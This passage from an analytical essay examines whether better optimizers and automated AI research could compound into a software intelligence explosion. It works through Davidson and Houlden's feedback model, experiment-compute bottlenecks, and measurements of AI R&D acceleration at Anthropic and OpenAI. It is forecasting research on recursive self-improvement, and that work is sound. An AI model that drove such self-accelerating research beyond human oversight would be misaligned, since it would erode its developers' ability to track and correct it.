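The slopes of the loss curves determine how fast it grows. Suppose an old and a new method both follow L = E + A/C^α, but the new one has a larger exponent. To match the new method at a budget of C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(α_new/α_old), so

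speedup ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. With these exponents, the speedup from switching to transformers grows as C^0.39, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. They estimate that all the progress they reconstructed gives a speedup of about 20× at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²².

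Even a much weaker dependence on scale would matter for an optimizer. If a 1.4× speedup grew as C^0.1 while compute grew 4.1× a year, it would increase by 15% a year and reach 2.8× after five years, which is worth over 11 months of progress at g = 3. If Muon's speedup instead shrinks as a simple fit to the first Stanford results suggests, it would be 1.01× at 100 billion parameters, worth about three days.

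The extra benefit comes only with extra compute, so a developer with a fixed budget doesn't get it. Its size also depends on the baseline. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers rises by about 63% a year as budgets grow, but Gundlach and colleagues count a constant 2× gain over ordinary transformers. That constant is disputed, since Forethought cites studies in which the advantage grows with compute and reaches 7× or even 20×.

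There is little evidence that the advantage of better optimizers grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same scaling slope for SGD and AdamW. METR names Muon as an innovation that complements scale, but Qiu and colleagues found that its speedup stayed roughly constant as models grew, and Wen and colleagues found that it shrank. Muon may still benefit from scale indirectly, because its lead over AdamW widens with batch size and larger runs tend to use larger batches. ADANA is a more direct candidate because its speedup over AdamW grew with the length of training, though this has only been shown in small models.

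Small experiments can easily miss an optimizer whose advantage grows with scale, because at small budgets it may look no better than an older method, or even worse. Forethought points out that such an optimizer becomes easier to notice at larger budgets, where it can beat even a well-tuned older method. The optimizer speedrun uses a small model and short runs, so such a method would fail there, even though it could be worth more to a large developer than the contest's winner.

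## Whether automated research could make such gains compound

Converting a speedup into months assumes that people keep improving AI software at about their usual pace. If AI systems did the research, a better optimizer could help train systems that are better at research, which could find the next improvement sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. "Software" here means everything except hardware: optimizers, network designs, training data, post-training and the tools built around a model. The scenario starts once AI systems can do all of an AI developer's research work, which current systems cannot do.

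### Forethought's model of the loop

Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces better software, and better software makes better AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, wrote this loop as three relations, shown here without their scaling constants:

growth of S per year ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β)
R ∝ L^α × C^(1−α)
L ∝ S

S is the level of software, roughly how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. R is research input, which combines labour L with experiment compute C. The exponent α sets the weight of labour relative to compute. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

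With C fixed, substituting the last two relations into the first gives a percentage growth rate proportional to S^(λα − β). Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio of the two r:

r = λα/β

In words, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1, a doubling of effort doubles the software, which doubles the AI labour available, and progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1, progress accelerates. Each doubling of software takes

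2^(λα(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. If λα is 0.5, for example, the tenth doubling takes 59% as long as the first when r = 1.2, but eight times as long when r = 0.6.

The size of the acceleration also depends on two other quantities. The first is the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, which Davidson and Houlden put at 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×. They assume that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. The second is the distance to the limits of software, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With these inputs, they estimate a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and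 put little faith in the specific numbers.

The median r is close to the threshold, so acceleration might not last long. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, progress would accelerate until software was about 46 times as efficient, then gradually slow down.

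### The optimizer as a capped factor

Software efficiency is roughly a product of factors, one of which is the optimizer. Suppose r is 1.2 for software as a whole, optimizers supply a quarter of every doubling, and better optimizers can add at most another 2×.

Each doubling of efficiency then combines a 1.19× gain from optimizers with a 1.68× gain from everything else. After four doublings, software is 16 times as efficient, with 2× from optimizers and 8× from the rest. At that point optimizers can improve no further, so each doubling of cumulative research effort brings only 0.9 doublings of software efficiency instead of 1.2. Because r is now below 1, progress slows. Another 16-fold gain requires cumulative effort to grow about 22-fold, compared with 10-fold if optimizers had kept improving.

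The outcome depends heavily on the optimizer's share. The table uses the same 2× cap and starting r of 1.2, with λα again set to 0.5.

| Optimizers' share of each doubling | Total gain when the 2× runs out | r afterwards | Length of each later doubling relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,000,000× | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 16× | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 4× | 0.6 | 1.26 |

The historical evidence favors the first row, since a gain as large as AdamW's over SGD makes up only about 6% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. In that case, running out of better optimizers would hardly change r, but better optimizers would also contribute little to the loop before they ran out. On Davidson and Houlden's scale, a 2× gain covers 0.3 of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 2% to 5%.

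The example leaves out the researchers who had worked on optimizers. If they move to other problems, the rest of software gets a one-off boost, but r stays at its new, lower value. The example also assumes that the other factors have no caps. If they reach caps one after another, r falls in steps, and Davidson and Houlden's steady decline approximates this.

A better optimizer also increases AI research labour less directly than the relation L ∝ S suggests. To get more labour from cheaper training, a developer must first complete another training run, using the saving to produce either a more capable model or a smaller one of equal quality that costs less to run.

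### What optimizers suggest about compounding

Optimizer research looks like a favourable case for automation, so a sceptic can treat its modest results as a warning. In careful comparisons, the best new optimizers are mostly only 1.1× to 1.4× more token-efficient than AdamW. On the optimizer speedrun, extending Claude Fable 5's run from one day to almost nine cut its recipe from 3,010 steps to 2,726, or about 3% per doubling of run time. That corresponds to an r of about 0.05. Software would need about 22 components with the same returns, all receiving steadily growing effort, to bring the total r above 1.

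This estimate is probably too low because it counts only the agent's own effort. The starting recipe already contained years of human work, so a week of agent time may not have doubled cumulative effort even once. The contest also rules out most other ways to improve software.

Those who expect compounding can reply that small gains multiply. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading developers often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Ten gains of 1.2× would multiply to 6.2× if fully independent. But gains often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined four changes to the transformer.

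A better reply is that the measured ceilings apply only to known methods. Schmidt and colleagues found no clear winner among 15 tuned optimizers in 2020, so a forecaster then could have concluded that little room for improvement remained. SOAP and Muon appeared four years later. Full Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP at very large batch sizes, and that is not a proven limit either.

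Fewer sequential steps could matter more to the loop than fewer tokens. Forethought lists the months needed to train each new model as one of two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a 90-day run uses a tenth of a developer's chips, at the critical batch size. Moving it to all the chips, with batches ten times as large, would cut it to nine days if scaling were perfect, but to only about 50 days by the critical batch size formula. An optimizer with a minimum step count 5.4 times lower would finish in about 13 days, using some 40% more compute than the original run.

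No such optimizer exists, since full Gauss-Newton saved steps but not time. The developer would also have to stop its other experiments for those 13 days. Still, this is the most direct way better optimizers could speed up the whole loop. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusions also hold in a variant of their model where developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs.

### Experiment compute as the bottleneck

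Forethought's other obstacle is the fixed supply of compute for experiments. Its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers considered a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and guessed that AI progress overall would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One listed optimizers among the many things that extra labour could improve, but said that testing the ideas would still take compute. The sample is tiny, and the interviews predate AI agents that could run experiments unaided for days.

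Confirming a small gain on a large model can take a great deal of compute. At Chinchilla's size, lowering the loss by 0.1% takes roughly 7% more compute, so a 1.1× speedup should lower it by only about 0.13%. Identical runs in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, on much smaller models, differed by about 0.1%. If large runs vary as much, a developer would need about five with each optimizer to detect the gain at two standard errors. Each run takes 5.9 × 10²³ operations, or about 155,000 chip-hours at the speed NVIDIA measured with AdamW on its GB300 chips. The ten runs would take almost 1,000 times as many chip-hours as Fable's entire search on the speedrun, even though the GB300s are faster than the chips Fable used. Large runs may well be less noisy, in which case fewer would be needed.

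A 1.1× gain saves only 9% of a training run's compute, so no developer would test it this way. A more realistic test trains one model with a tenth of the final run's compute and compares it with an existing baseline. Even that uses about as much compute as the gain saves on one final run, and retuning the learning rate multiplies the amount needed. The test is worthwhile if the gain carries over to several later runs, or if the developer tests many changes at once. Ten independent 1.1× gains would combine to 2.6×, which is easy to detect, but the combined test would not show which of the ten changes had helped.

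AI labour can reduce this cost by discarding bad ideas on small models, but only if results on small models hold for large ones. Josephson distinguishes advances that help at any scale from compute-dependent advances, whose benefit appears only with a lot of compute. On a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, three changes that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5×. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the main example of a compute-dependent advance, gives a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent advances. If future breakthroughs follow that pattern, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could miss the most valuable ones.

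The 99% figure comes almost entirely from the transformer and its derivatives. Josephson's experiments also used a single model size, so the evidence for scale dependence comes mainly from earlier papers. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs take place near the largest scale. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading developer may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects.

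Muon belongs mostly to the first group, since its advantage was visible in a model with 124 million parameters. Similar optimizers are therefore easy for AI agents to find, but their gains are among the smaller ones. An optimizer that helps only with batches of tens of millions of tokens would belong to the second group and be much harder to find.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) uses a thought experiment to challenge the idea that compute would hold AI labour back. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years.

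| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median | Today's mix | World's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp would surely accomplish much less than NormalCorp, even with the same compute. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If having less labour slows progress that much, having more should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. The essay's best guess is 20 times.

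The symmetry could fail if companies already balance labour against compute. Cutting labour could then hurt much more than adding it helps, just as a farm would grow much less wheat with 100 times less water but might grow hardly any extra with 100 times more. The essay argues that today's balance is unlikely to be special, because researchers have remained productive while their compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012. A commenter answered that research is limited by the number of experiments that can be run near the largest scale, which did not grow over that period. AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many more experiments close to its size, but the commenter doubted that such work on GPT-2-sized models could have produced reasoning models. The objection is weaker for optimizers, because differences in loss between them can be measured even on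 very small models.

These guesses imply different views of how well labour can replace compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace with compute fixed takes 3.5 times as much labour. The next table gives the labour exponent implied by each estimate, treating faster thinking and more copies as equivalent.

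| Estimate | Increase in labour | Speed-up | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's interviews | 900× | 2× to 20× | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 900× | 2× to 32×, median 8× | 0.10 to 0.51, median 0.31 |
| *Slow corporations* | 2,500× | about 20× | 0.38 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 900× | 42× | 0.55 |

The comparison is loose because the interviewees assumed compute would keep growing, and because AutomatedCorp's staff are also more talented. But the estimates for enormous increases in labour mostly imply lower exponents than Greenblatt's formula. That would make sense if labour replaces compute fairly well at first and less well as compute becomes the scarcer input.

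### Current measures of automated research

Choosing better experiments could ease the bottleneck, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly. AI models and 24 human experts were given eight open-ended research tasks, including pretraining language models and selecting training data. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming. The compute budget was 40 hours on a single H100.

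Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best experts' scores with 2.3× less compute (95% interval 1.15× to 4.37×). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have quickly become better at reaching expert-level results with few experiments, but their progress beyond that level has been steadier.

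When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a published forecast, the probability that better experiment selection alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. The tasks give quick, clear feedback, as small optimizer experiments do, but none required participants to show that a method still worked on a much larger model. A 2.3× gain in choosing experiments would help an agent find promising optimizers, but it would not lower the cost of the large run needed to confirm that one works.

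METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) studied work closer to training efficiency. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8× speed-up. This pilot compared two AI models rather than AI-assisted and unaided people, and a script can run faster without a better optimizer.

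OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

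Monitoring runs is a large part of optimizer research, so the 79% figure is encouraging. The low figure for serving code may be a bad sign, because matrix-based optimizers also need fast, specialised code to work across many chips. Success rates do not translate directly into speed. If agents instantly completed 46% of a researcher's work and the researcher did the rest at the usual pace, the work would go 1.85 times as fast.

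Agents remain weaker on tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on coding and on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is easy to check an improvement to an existing optimizer, but much harder to check a decision about whether to pursue an unfamiliar idea that looks bad on small models. The largest gains may depend on such decisions.

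The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the underlying benchmark estimate was 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. The estimate fell to 1.4× when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

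Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The benchmark estimate also describes finished models, so it cannot be used to determine how much of the acceleration came from more efficient pretraining, let alone from better optimizers.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and part of the credit should go to that compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would then fall below 50%. He infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a measurement. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments can grow separately.

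Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the twofold acceleration rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, because labour growth sped up while compute growth did not. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right about research compute. Davidson still considers later compute bottlenecks plausible and thinks progress could slow if many methods work only at scales a developer cannot reach. METR's assessment made Davidson moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, though Davidson thinks it "could go either way" and expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.
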